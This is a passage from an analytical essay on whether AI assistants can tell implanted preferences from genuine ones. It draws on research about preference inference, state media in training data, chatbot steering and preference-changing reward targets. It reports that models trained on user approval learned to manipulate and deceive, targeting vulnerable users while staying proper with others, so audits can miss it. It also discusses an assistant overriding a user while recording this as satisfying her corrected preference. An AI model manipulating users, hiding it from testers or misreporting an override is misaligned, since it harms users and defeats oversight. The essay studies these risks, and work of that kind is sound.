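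Watching how a person arrived at her view may also help an AI tell whether it was implanted. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who tries to infer the preferences of someone still discovering them, such as a viewer who samples several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer knows only that the average value to her of her choices approaches that of the best option, it can identify that option but not how much she values the others. If her choices follow the Boltzmann formula and her estimates of the options' values approach the true values, the observer can also recover those values, up to a constant.

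Both results assume that she receives the true value of whatever she picks and learns from it. The viewer learns what a thriller is like by watching one, but the worker who refuses every invitation never learns what a meeting is like. Her estimate could settle on what the newspaper told her, and an observer relying on these results would mistake that for her true preference. An assistant should therefore trust a refusal more from someone who has belonged to a union than from someone who has only read about one.

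To judge one instruction about email by this evidence, the assistant would need a file on the worker's upbringing, reading and past votes. If her employer supplied the software, the employer could use such files to identify workers who might join a union.

### Goals and mistakes

So far the examples have assumed that the worker acts sensibly on what she wants, apart from random slips. People also make systematic mistakes, and an AI that has to infer their mistakes and their goals together faces a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. One part is her goals, R. The other is a "planner", p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that fits:

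p(R) = π

They prove that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner would turn those goals into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the goals and produce the behaviour regardless. The worker's refusals therefore fit a dislike of unions and a sensible planner, but they also fit a strong wish to join and a planner that always acts against it.

The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves their product unchanged, so a woman who reliably chooses what she values behaves exactly like a woman with the opposite values who reliably chooses what she hates. Programmers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, which is a very reasonable assumption about people but not one that their choices can confirm.

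Observing the person in more situations would not help, since a planner specifies what she does in every situation. The possible harm is large, because whatever an AI does on her behalf, she might have goals under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

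- She has no goals and simply behaves as she does.
- Her only goal is to do, at each moment, exactly what she does.
- Her only goal is to avoid doing what she does, and she always picks the worst action by that standard.

A programmer can write each of these explanations by taking a description of her behaviour and adding a few lines. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which the goals and the planner are both reversed so that the behaviour stays the same, and writing it takes hardly any more code. An AI judging by simplicity therefore has almost no reason to prefer the explanation in which she wants to avoid unions to the one in which she wants to join one.

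Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it must include a lot of detail about human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the explanation would have to include how much more. This is a conjecture, and the weakest part of their case. Human behaviour is very complicated, so a complicated account of goals and biases could still be the shortest way to generate it. Physicists could replace their laws with a list of everything that happens, but they don't conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. The mirror images are a problem even if the conjecture is false.

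People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation, which they call normative assumptions. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give as an example the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. They think a full list of such assumptions would be far too long to write by hand.

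An AI could make some of these assumptions by adjusting β. Developers usually keep β fixed, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying it so that a system gives less weight to judgments likely to reflect a bias. An assistant could similarly use a low β for the worker's choices about unions, but it would first have to know that those were the distorted ones. Even then, a low β would only make the assistant less sure of what she wants, and it still would not know which way the newspaper pushed her.

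### The same life, described twice

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to manipulation. They imagine a person in two conditions. In the first she acts on her usual goals, and in the second an outside agent has made her act as if she had goals it chose. She might be acting rationally in both conditions but want different things in each. Or her goals might be the same throughout, and the agent has stopped her from acting on them in the second. Both explanations fit everything she does.

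So even a complete record of June's life, with the date of every newspaper she read, might show that the newspaper caused her refusals but could not establish whether it gave her a new preference or diverted her from one she still has. Armstrong and Mindermann think it very unlikely that the chosen goals are the person's real ones, but they acknowledge that this judgment rests on intuition.

Their definition of overriding someone's goals also has an odd result. An agent overrides a person's goals when it puts her in a situation where she serves those goals badly, compared with how she would serve them in another situation the agent could have arranged. By that standard, an assistant that merely failed to make her perfectly rational would have overridden them. They acknowledge that the framework does not yet capture "self-determination".

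How a person reaches a decision may reveal more about what they want than the decision itself. In one example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. He has been betting confidently. She matches his bet, which ends the game. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds them. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but anyone who could read her reasoning would know which one she had.

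An assistant can ask June for her reasons, though it cannot read her reasoning directly. If she mentions corrupt officials and every case she cites comes from the company's newspaper, that is some evidence of where her view came from. The assistant still has to interpret her answer, and she may not know the real reason herself.

### Wants that people hide

Preference falsification is an easier case, because the person privately wants something different from what she says she wants. In Kuran's theory, what someone says in public depends on what she privately wants, how others will reward or punish her for saying it, and how much she minds pretending. When nobody can see her, the punishment disappears and her behaviour changes.

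Suppose a worker values joining the union at 1 and being seen to join at −3. With β at 1, she accepts 12% of the invitations her manager can see and 73% of those he can't. June accepts one invitation in 150 whether or not anyone is watching. An assistant that could compare public and private behaviour would soon notice the worker's fear, but it would learn nothing new about June.

Researchers can detect hidden preferences without asking anyone to state them. In a list experiment, they give half of a group of workers four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I would like a union here". Each worker says only how many of the statements she agrees with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of the workers want a union. The method cannot identify which workers do, which protects them but makes it of little use to an assistant that serves one of them.

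Public behaviour can be very misleading while people are afraid to dissent. Kuran argued in April 1989 that revolutions come as a surprise because people hide their opposition until enough others have shown theirs. The Berlin Wall fell that November. A system trained on what East Germans said in public a year earlier would probably have overestimated how many supported their government.

A preference that one generation fakes can also become sincere in the next, and private behaviour then no longer exposes the falsification. Kuran points out that people who hide an opinion also hide the facts and arguments behind it. If the older workers in the town never mention the strike that won a pay rise, their children will not hear of it and may sincerely see no point in a union. A list experiment would then show little support for one, and the children's public and private behaviour would match.

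### What people click on and what they say they want

An AI can sometimes compare two signals from the same person. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for 806 users of Twitter (now X), made in February 2023. The platform ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. The researchers collected the first ten tweets this system would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether she wanted to see more like it.

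Twitter's ranking favoured angry and partisan tweets. Its selection expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the most recent tweets, and 0.24 more hostility to the user's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users rated Twitter's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with tweets in order of date. For political tweets, then, users' stated preferences differed from those revealed by their behaviour.

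Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from leaving out tweets from the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostile content fell sharply without this loss of tweets from the other side. This required them to decide, independently of the ratings, that hostility was bad.

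The study's third timeline could draw on only about twenty tweets per user, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the researchers looked at each person's timelines at a single point in time. They also didn't test what happens when someone tries to manipulate either signal. Still, the results suggest that engagement is easier to manipulate quickly than ratings. A company that wants attention for its view of unions can post something infuriating about them. The worker may stop to read it or reply angrily without agreeing with any of it, and the system will show her more. To manipulate her rating, the company has to get her to say that she wants such posts.

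Engagement can also rise when a service fails people. Gorman and Armstrong describe research on clicks that users made because they could not find what they were looking for. A system that tried to increase clicks would have made the service worse.

Stated preferences, however, are easier to falsify than behavior. A worker who thinks her manager can see her ratings can give the expected answer more easily than she can control how long she pauses over a post. A company with twenty years to influence people can also change both what they say and what they do. June would click on a story about a corrupt union official, and she would also say she wanted more like it. A gap between what someone clicks on and what she asks for is a sign that one of the two may be misleading, but a thoroughly implanted preference may leave no gap.

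Companies often have more reason to use engagement than stated preferences. Netflix once offered a prize for better predictions of customers' ratings but, according to Gorman and Armstrong, found that what people watched was more useful for its business. Milli and colleagues write that platforms rarely have users' stated preferences for most of what they show.

### If the inference were perfect

Even if researchers solved all these problems and an AI knew exactly what each person wanted, its behavior would still depend on its objective. Gorman and Armstrong simulated video recommenders that chose from a thousand new videos a day. Each video had some features that users enjoyed and others, such as cliffhangers, that kept them watching without benefiting them. Two of the recommenders knew each user's preferences perfectly. One picked whatever the user was most likely to finish, and users finished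 77% of its choices. The other picked what the user would enjoy most, and users finished 46% of its choices.

Gorman and Armstrong scored each choice against whatever the user would otherwise have done with the time. The recommender optimized for finished videos averaged about −2.4, and the one optimized for enjoyment averaged about +3. The exact figures depend on the simulation's setup, which defined the tricks as worth nothing to users. But the example shows that a system with a complete model of people can still leave them worse off.

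A system that aims to give people what they want would act on June's dislike of unions, even if it could tell that the dislike was implanted. Suppose her assistant has read the owner's memos, and they prove that his newspaper implanted it. If the assistant's objective is to choose the action with the highest U(a), it compares −5 for accepting with 0 for declining, and it declines. The objective doesn't take into account where the −5 came from. The same is true of the basic assistance game, in which the robot tries to satisfy whatever preferences the human has.

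The third step of the argument therefore holds for an idealised system of this kind, because the system succeeds by its own standard when it correctly learns and satisfies an implanted preference. Commercial assistants also follow other rules, so researchers would have to test them, for instance by making the same request with different accounts of the user's past and checking whether the response changes.

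Developers could change the objective by multiplying each value by a weight based on its history. The weight would be 1 for a preference that is fully the person's own and lower for one that somebody implanted. Developers would have to decide how much to take off for a lie, a one-sided newspaper or a strict upbringing. More data about June would not settle those numbers, because the disagreement is about which influences should count against a preference. If the weight for her dislike of unions were zero, the assistant would need another basis for deciding what to do with her email.

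Without such a change, a more accurate assistant serves the owner's purpose more reliably. A system with a poor model of June might occasionally let a union invitation through by mistake, but one with a perfect model would decline them all.

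## Whether AI systems make implanted preferences last

An assistant that declines every union invitation for June removes occasions on which she might have changed her own opinion of unions, although it does not change that opinion itself. This matters to step four of the argument, which depends on whether the company's influence now lasts longer than it would have without assistants.

### Taking up a view and dropping it

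Suppose a share x of the town's workers have a dislike of unions that the company implanted. Each year a fraction s of the other workers take up the dislike, and a fraction r of those who have it abandon it. The share then changes each year by

s(1 − x) − rx

It settles where the two flows are equal, at

x* = s / (s + r)

With invented rates of s = 0.02 and r = 0.08, the share settles at 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%. If assistants halve r to 0.04, the share rises to 0.02 / 0.06, or 33%, even though the company is no more persuasive.

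The company could also get to 33% by doubling s to 0.04 and leaving r alone. Surveys would look the same in both cases. But if the newspaper then closed and nobody else took up the view, ten years later 14% of workers would still hold it in the town where the company had doubled s, compared with 22% in the town where assistants had halved r. That 22% is higher than the 20% who held the view at the height of the company's campaign in a town without assistants. So r matters more than s for entrenchment.

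The change is also slow. If every worker had got an assistant four years ago and r had halved that day, the share would have risen only from 20% to 23%. The formula is crude, since it uses the same rates for everyone and leaves out what workers tell one another, but it suggests that little entrenchment would be visible yet, even if it has begun.

AI could change these rates through the text developers train it on, the instructions its owners give it, and what it learns from users' reactions.

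### State media in the training data

Developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages, and governments that control their press publish a lot of free text online. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of what happens to that text, five of them about China.

The researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long runs of words that also appeared in 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a government script or in 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government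 or news sites, so most of the wording had spread through other sites.

AI companies do not publish their training data, so in the second study the researchers tested commercial models for signs of the same text. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

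The third study was an experiment. Researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13b, a small open model that had seen little Chinese, on scripted news, on unscripted state-controlled news about the same subjects, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but weaker. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China is a democratic country.

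In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers GPT-3.5 gave to the same question asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs. On subjects unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

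Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of one language's speakers. Where the press was less free, commercial models' answers in the local language tended to be more favorable to the government than their answers in English.

Only the third study shows that state-coordinated text causes a slant, and only in small open models. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how closely the study's training resembles theirs. In the fourth and fifth studies, the language of the question caused the difference, but Chinese writing might be warmer about China even without state control. That explanation fits less well with the finding that several models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese than in English. The comparison of countries shows a correlation, some of which could arise because free newspapers compete partly by printing bad news about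 their own governments.

The researchers ran these audits in 2023 and 2024. When they repeated three of the studies on models current in 2026, the main results held. Every model they tested described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. The newer models also completed the state media's phrases far more often than the older ones had.

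Training data could make a government's influence last in a way that a newspaper could not, because a model trained on old articles may go on producing their claims when the newspaper itself is in an archive. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular training text without damaging the model. Readers may also accept claims from a chatbot that they would discount in a party newspaper, because language models "separate the message from the messenger", as Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

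None of the six studies measured people's opinions, so we can only guess whether readers of these answers keep their views for longer. The company's newspaper would also have trouble influencing a model this way. Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language few others use online. A small-town paper in English meets only the second condition. A national employers' federation or a large union might have more influence. A smaller study of vaccine schedules in 59 countries suggests that health authorities can also influence models' answers.

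### What remains on the open web

The mix of news available for training is also changing. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million articles by state-owned or state-supported media from web text collections that developers use for training. They separated outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT, from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

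State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Li and colleagues also applied the 2025 labels to every year, and in those labels the American government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, changed from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

The most recent jump, from about 60% to 93%, happened mainly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. Many object, with good reason, to AI companies using their work without payment. But when the better newspapers withdraw, the collection keeps those whose publishers want them copied widely. If the independent paper in the next city blocked these programs and the company's paper did not, a model would learn about the town's labour disputes from the company's account.

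State media matter most in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the collection, and more than half of that share comes from controlled outlets. But a large share of state media doesn't necessarily indicate propaganda, since they also supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all from independent broadcasters.

Li and colleagues' figure for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. This is a likelier reason for the gap than the differences between their collections. A developer who blocked only state media sites would therefore miss most of the outlets' text.

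Many chatbots now also search for pages while composing an answer, so state media could influence answers without being in the training data. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about which country owns a disputed territory. When they gave models articles from one claimant's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claim, and English articles written for foreigners had the largest effect. Articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent between languages but less likely to agree with Wikipedia. All four models were from 2024, and newer ones may weigh their sources better.

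### Instructions from the owner

Whoever runs a chatbot can change its answers without retraining it. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the chatbot Grok to add context to posts. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) recreated the feature and tested it on posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more than pro-choice ones. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, the researchers then removed X's instructions one by one and traced the imbalance to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary".

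The line does not mention abortion, so X may not have intended the slant. But a company that can do this by accident could presumably do much more on purpose. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI has acknowledged that a change to its software steered its chatbot, Grok, towards a particular political topic.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked models from several companies to turn people's writing into better social media posts. The models changed what the posts argued, even when told to preserve the meaning. The changes tended to favour gun control, legal marijuana and feminism, and to disfavour atheism and the death penalty. Different companies' models leaned in similar directions, so switching models would have done little to avoid the problem.

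The researchers then simulated how edited posts would spread through real networks of users on X and Facebook. Small shifts added up because each simulated user read posts that an AI had nudged and then wrote posts for it to nudge again. This result comes from a mathematical model, and real readers might ignore a slightly altered post or notice that their friends had all begun to sound alike.

An instruction is easier to reverse than training data. X could delete its line in a minute, and a new owner could replace it with the opposite instruction. This may make influence less durable because, as in Kunievsky's model of elites, easier persuasion also helps the next person in charge. Control of a chatbot entrenches a view only while the same people, or people who agree with them, keep control.

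Laws can make control more durable. China's rules on generative AI extend its internet censorship to language models and require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which contrasts them with legislation in democratic countries. A Chinese company could not simply choose to give franker answers, and its competitors work under the same rules. In the repeat of Waight and colleagues' studies, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine current models, in both English and Chinese.

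It is hard to tell how much of such a difference comes from law. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl et al., 2026) found that models' political answers vary with the region they come from, but region also affects which texts developers choose and which languages they support. A Russian model might echo Russian newspapers because of a regulator, or just because it was trained mostly on Russian text.

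### A website with one owner

People outside governments and AI companies can influence chatbots too. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former technology executive, used AI agents to build the Ballot Brief, a website about candidates in the American elections of November 2026. He designed it partly for chatbots to read. In tests described in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026), the Washington Post asked chatbots for a voter guide for an address in each of about 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.

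The Post found numerous mistakes on the site. For example, the site credited one senator with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, also worries about bias, because Ezrick used to work for Rumble, a video service popular on the right. But the errors the Post describes look more like carelessness than propaganda. Ezrick says he aims for accuracy, and he changed how the site works after the Post contacted him.

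This counts against the idea that chatbots only amplify the powerful. A union with one competent volunteer could publish its real dues and the terms of its last five contracts, and an assistant might cite them to Marta the next day. That would be a considerable change in the company town, where the union has never had a newspaper. The company could publish its own site, but it would no longer be the only source.

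The advantage may not last, because AI companies decide which sites their chatbots use. After the Post told OpenAI about its results, ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell to 4%. OpenAI was probably right to act, but the site had little power of its own if it could lose within days the prominence it had gained over months. Faulty security settings had also been blocking ChatGPT from Ballotpedia, which is larger and more carefully edited. Its absence may have helped the Ballot Brief, much as independent newspapers that block collection leave more room for controlled ones.

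### Systems that gain by changing their users

An AI system can also affect what people want without anyone intending it, if its training rewards it for users' reactions. Kanwal and Tran built their model on the one in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, in which the AI's actions can change both the state of the world, w, and the user's "cognitive state", θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. Her score for an action a, R_θ(wₜ, aₜ, wₜ₊₁), depends on θ, so she can score the same action high today and low after her cognitive state changes. Developers who want the AI to maximise her total score therefore have to decide which of her cognitive states to use for scoring.

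Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. If the system scores each action by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him a theory loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at every later step. Over three or more steps, the system scores higher by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general version for people with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the system can score higher on average in the long run after the change than before it, the best policy over a long enough period is always to change the user's preferences.

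That result applies to the company town. If votes for a union keep failing, a worker who wants no union is easier to satisfy than one who wants a union. A system that aimed to satisfy workers over many years would therefore have a reason to shift them toward wanting no union, and no reason to shift them the other way. This would benefit the company even if it didn't know the system existed.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets for an AI.

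| Target | Whose judgment counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Gives even freer rein, since her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts | The user as she would have become without the AI | Cannot aim for anything better than that, and may still reward influence |
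| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, with no regard for later steps | Can still reward quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user that developers consider correct | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of her, each of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

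Recommender systems trained to increase clicks over time resemble the first target, and ordinary training from human ratings resembles the second. Both targets reward the AI fairly directly for changing the user. The initial, natural-shift, myopic and privileged targets can also reward this in some situations. Only the two targets that often lead the AI to do nothing reliably rule out influence that some version of the user would regret.

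Under the initial-reward target, June's assistant serves the preferences she has when it first meets her, after twenty years of the newspaper. This may look respectful, because the assistant takes her as she is and has no direct reason to change her. But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep feeding them to him, and to bring him back if he drifts away. Learning his preferences again later might not help, since he would probably ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In terms of the two rates, such a system works to lower r.

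The strictest target has a different problem in June's case, because it requires the approval of every version of her that could come about, including the one the newspaper produced. That version would have a veto over any attempt to loosen the preference the newspaper implanted.

The mathematics does not determine which version of a person is authentic. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story, in which the influence looks like a favour. If the example involved vegetables that Bob would come to love, instead of theories that he dreads, few people would object. The examples also show only which policies would score best, so researchers need experiments to find out whether training leads to those policies.

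### Training on users' approval

An early experiment suggested that training AI systems to win users' approval can teach them to manipulate people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

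That second result suggests that audits can miss manipulation. A tester who posed as an ordinary, sceptical worker could report that an assistant was fair, even while it flattered the few workers who responded best to flattery. But the experiment used simulated users and models that are now old. It shows that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often this happens in products that companies also train and test for safety.

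Approval would not always favour the company's view either. June might reward an assistant for agreeing that unions are corrupt, and a union organiser might reward his for agreeing that managers are greedy. Both would find it a little harder to change their minds, whoever had shaped their opinions.

### Answers that lean towards the user

Some assistants now remember earlier conversations and use them to tailor their answers. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), the researcher Rafael Batista says a chatbot may select material that strengthens a user's existing leaning, so people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

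Just before the November 2026 elections, Princeton researchers tested part of this idea in an audit reported in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. Through each person's own account, they asked the same political questions twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. They repeated the questions because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. Two other AI models, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans).

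With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side. They seldom contained open advice, and the raters found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. The slant was mostly in what the answers emphasised, so users would find it hard to notice.

The researchers switched memory on and off for the same people, so they can be fairly confident that it caused the difference. But the difference is small, the results are preliminary, and the AI raters may be biased. Personalisation can also make an answer more balanced while moving it towards the user's side. In one published example, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. In another, personalisation made the answer much more partisan, with a Democrat in Michigan getting one rated 0 without memory and −3 with it.

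The audit measured answers, not whether people became more attached to their views after reading the answers. It also could not distinguish implanted opinions from others. This second limit hardly matters here, because a feature that leans towards whatever a user already thinks will lean towards June's implanted dislike as readily as Pat's considered one.

### When people and AI learn from each other

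People learn from AI systems, whose developers train them partly on what people write. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study how a group might get stuck in a false belief in this way, and define lock-in as a belief becoming irreversibly entrenched. In their mathematical model, N individuals try to estimate some quantity. Two numbers, λ₁ and λ₂, represent how far the people and the AI trust each other. The outcome depends on whether

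(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

is greater than 1. At 0.9, the group's estimate moved towards the truth in their simulations. At 1.0 it still tended that way, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1 it settled on a false value in every one of 15 runs.

For example, a worker might guess that union dues cost eight hours' pay a week, and an assistant might pick up the guess and repeat it to her colleagues. If her colleagues treat the assistant's answer as independent evidence, they become surer of the figure and repeat it themselves, and the assistant then finds more people who believe it. Above the threshold, this repetition outweighs any new evidence.

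With 101 people, the threshold falls where λ₁ and λ₂ are each 0.1. With a million, it falls where each is about 0.001, so taken literally, the model implies that very slight trust would trap the users of any popular chatbot. That seems too pessimistic, because real workers also get payslips, and Marta could learn the true dues from one, whatever everyone around her believed. The model is more plausible for beliefs that nobody can easily check, such as whether a union would make the plant close in ten years.

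It also concerns beliefs, and the false value need not benefit anyone. A powerful actor would benefit only if it supplied the early guesses. The company's newspaper is well placed to do that for the figure on dues, but once the loop had started, the company might find the belief as hard to change as everyone else did.

### How assistants could loosen a view

Even if all of this is true, assistants might still raise r, because the right comparison is with what people would otherwise have heard. Waight and colleagues compare a model's answers in Chinese with its answers in English. But someone who reads only Chinese would otherwise be reading Chinese newspapers, and an answer that flatters the government compared with the English one may still be franker than anything in them. Even the small model in their experiment called China an autocracy, in Chinese, before the researchers gave it extra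 training. A slanted chatbot may therefore be an improvement for readers who can use such a model, but not for those who can use only models that comply with China's rules.

The comparison favours assistants even more in the company town. An assistant there can find in seconds the successful strikes that the newspaper leaves out, and Marta can ask it what dues really cost without a neighbour overhearing. Experiments on persuasion give this hope some support. In one, conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political views but did not raise it. In another, corrections undid false beliefs that a chatbot had encouraged.

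People can also ask a chatbot to test their opinions. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), David Rand of Cornell says he gives his chatbot a standing instruction to tell him what is true, not what he wants to hear. He recommends putting the same question to several models and asking about any differences. Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern suggests using a chatbot to "interrogate your own thinking". The advice is sensible, but the people most likely to follow it already suspect they may be wrong. Others may ignore it, as many of the Beijing students ignored their uncensored internet access.

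If assistants doubled r to 0.16, the share of workers with the implanted view would settle at 0.02 / 0.18, or 11%, instead of 20%. Assistants could also have opposite effects on different people. Suppose half the workers ask for challenges, which doubles their r, while the other half let the assistant filter their messages, which halves it. The implanted view would settle at 11% in the first group and 33% in the second. The town's average would be 22%, close to the original 20%, so a survey that reported only the average would miss the large changes in both groups.

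Nobody has yet measured r with and without an assistant. Kalla's eight-week experiment shows that researchers can give people different chatbots for everyday use, though a study of entrenchment would have to last for years and focus on people who already hold the view. A large effect would not be hard to detect. If researchers followed 1,000 such workers without assistants and 1,000 with them, and assistants halved r from 0.08 to 0.04, about 80 in the first group and 40 in the second would give up the view within a year. If assistants lowered r only to 0.075, researchers would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect the change, but it would eventually raise the share who hold the view only from 20% to 21%.

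## Whether correcting preferences would hand more power to those who control the AI

If assistants do make the company's influence last, a developer could build one that works against it. The developer would then be doing something like what the newspaper owner did in one town, but in every town at once and perhaps for better reasons. People who agree on all the evidence about influence and inference could still disagree about whether anyone should have that power.

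### Berlin's warning

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) gave the classic warning about correcting people in their own name. It distinguishes negative liberty, the area in which a person can act without interference from others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that negative liberty concerns how many doors are open to someone, while positive liberty is more about going through the right doors for the right reasons. A worker who could join a union without losing her job has the door open, but if she stays out because she believes a false story about dues, she may still lack positive liberty.

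Berlin thinks the ideal of self-mastery starts out harmless and becomes dangerous in stages. It implies that each person has a part that commands and a part that obeys. People call the commanding part the "real" self and identify it with reason or long-term aims. Then somebody else claims to know what the real self wants, sometimes by identifying it with a church, a class or a state. That person can then force people to do what they plainly reject and tell them they have chosen it, which Berlin calls a "monstrous impersonation".

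He accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of justice or public health, if they would pursue these goals themselves were they better informed. But he rejects the further claim that they are therefore not being coerced. An official who fines a driver for not wearing a seat belt overrides him openly, and the driver can argue about it, but the driver has nothing left to argue about if the official says that his real self wanted the fine.

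Suppose an assistant decides that June's dislike of unions is not really hers and lets the invitations through. Its developer could record either that the assistant overrode her instruction or that it satisfied her corrected preference, which was to receive the invitations. By recording the second, the developer could report perfect satisfaction while June complained every day, and could treat each complaint as more evidence of what the newspaper had done to her.

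Berlin also objects to manipulation like the newspaper owner's. Later in the lecture, which he reprinted in 1969, he considers a tyrant or "hidden persuader" who conditions people to give up their original wishes. If freedom meant only being able to do what one wishes, this would set them free, but Berlin calls the result "the very antithesis of political freedom". His argument therefore shows that someone who overrides a want should admit to doing so, not that an assistant should obey every implanted want.

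Berlin also points out that negative liberty is compatible with autocracy, because a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects alone. Similarly, if an AI company rarely corrected its users' preferences, they would be free only as long as the company chose to hold back, and a new owner could choose differently. Berlin had in mind states with police and prisons, and an email assistant can do far less to June. But if her employer supplies the software, she cannot easily refuse it.

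### The costs of the two mistakes

An assistant can mistakenly serve a want that somebody implanted or correct one that is the person's own. People who oppose correction argue that the second mistake can have a larger effect. Serving June's implanted dislike leaves one newspaper's influence unchanged, but wrongly correcting Pat creates a new influence, and the same software may repeat that mistake with millions of people.

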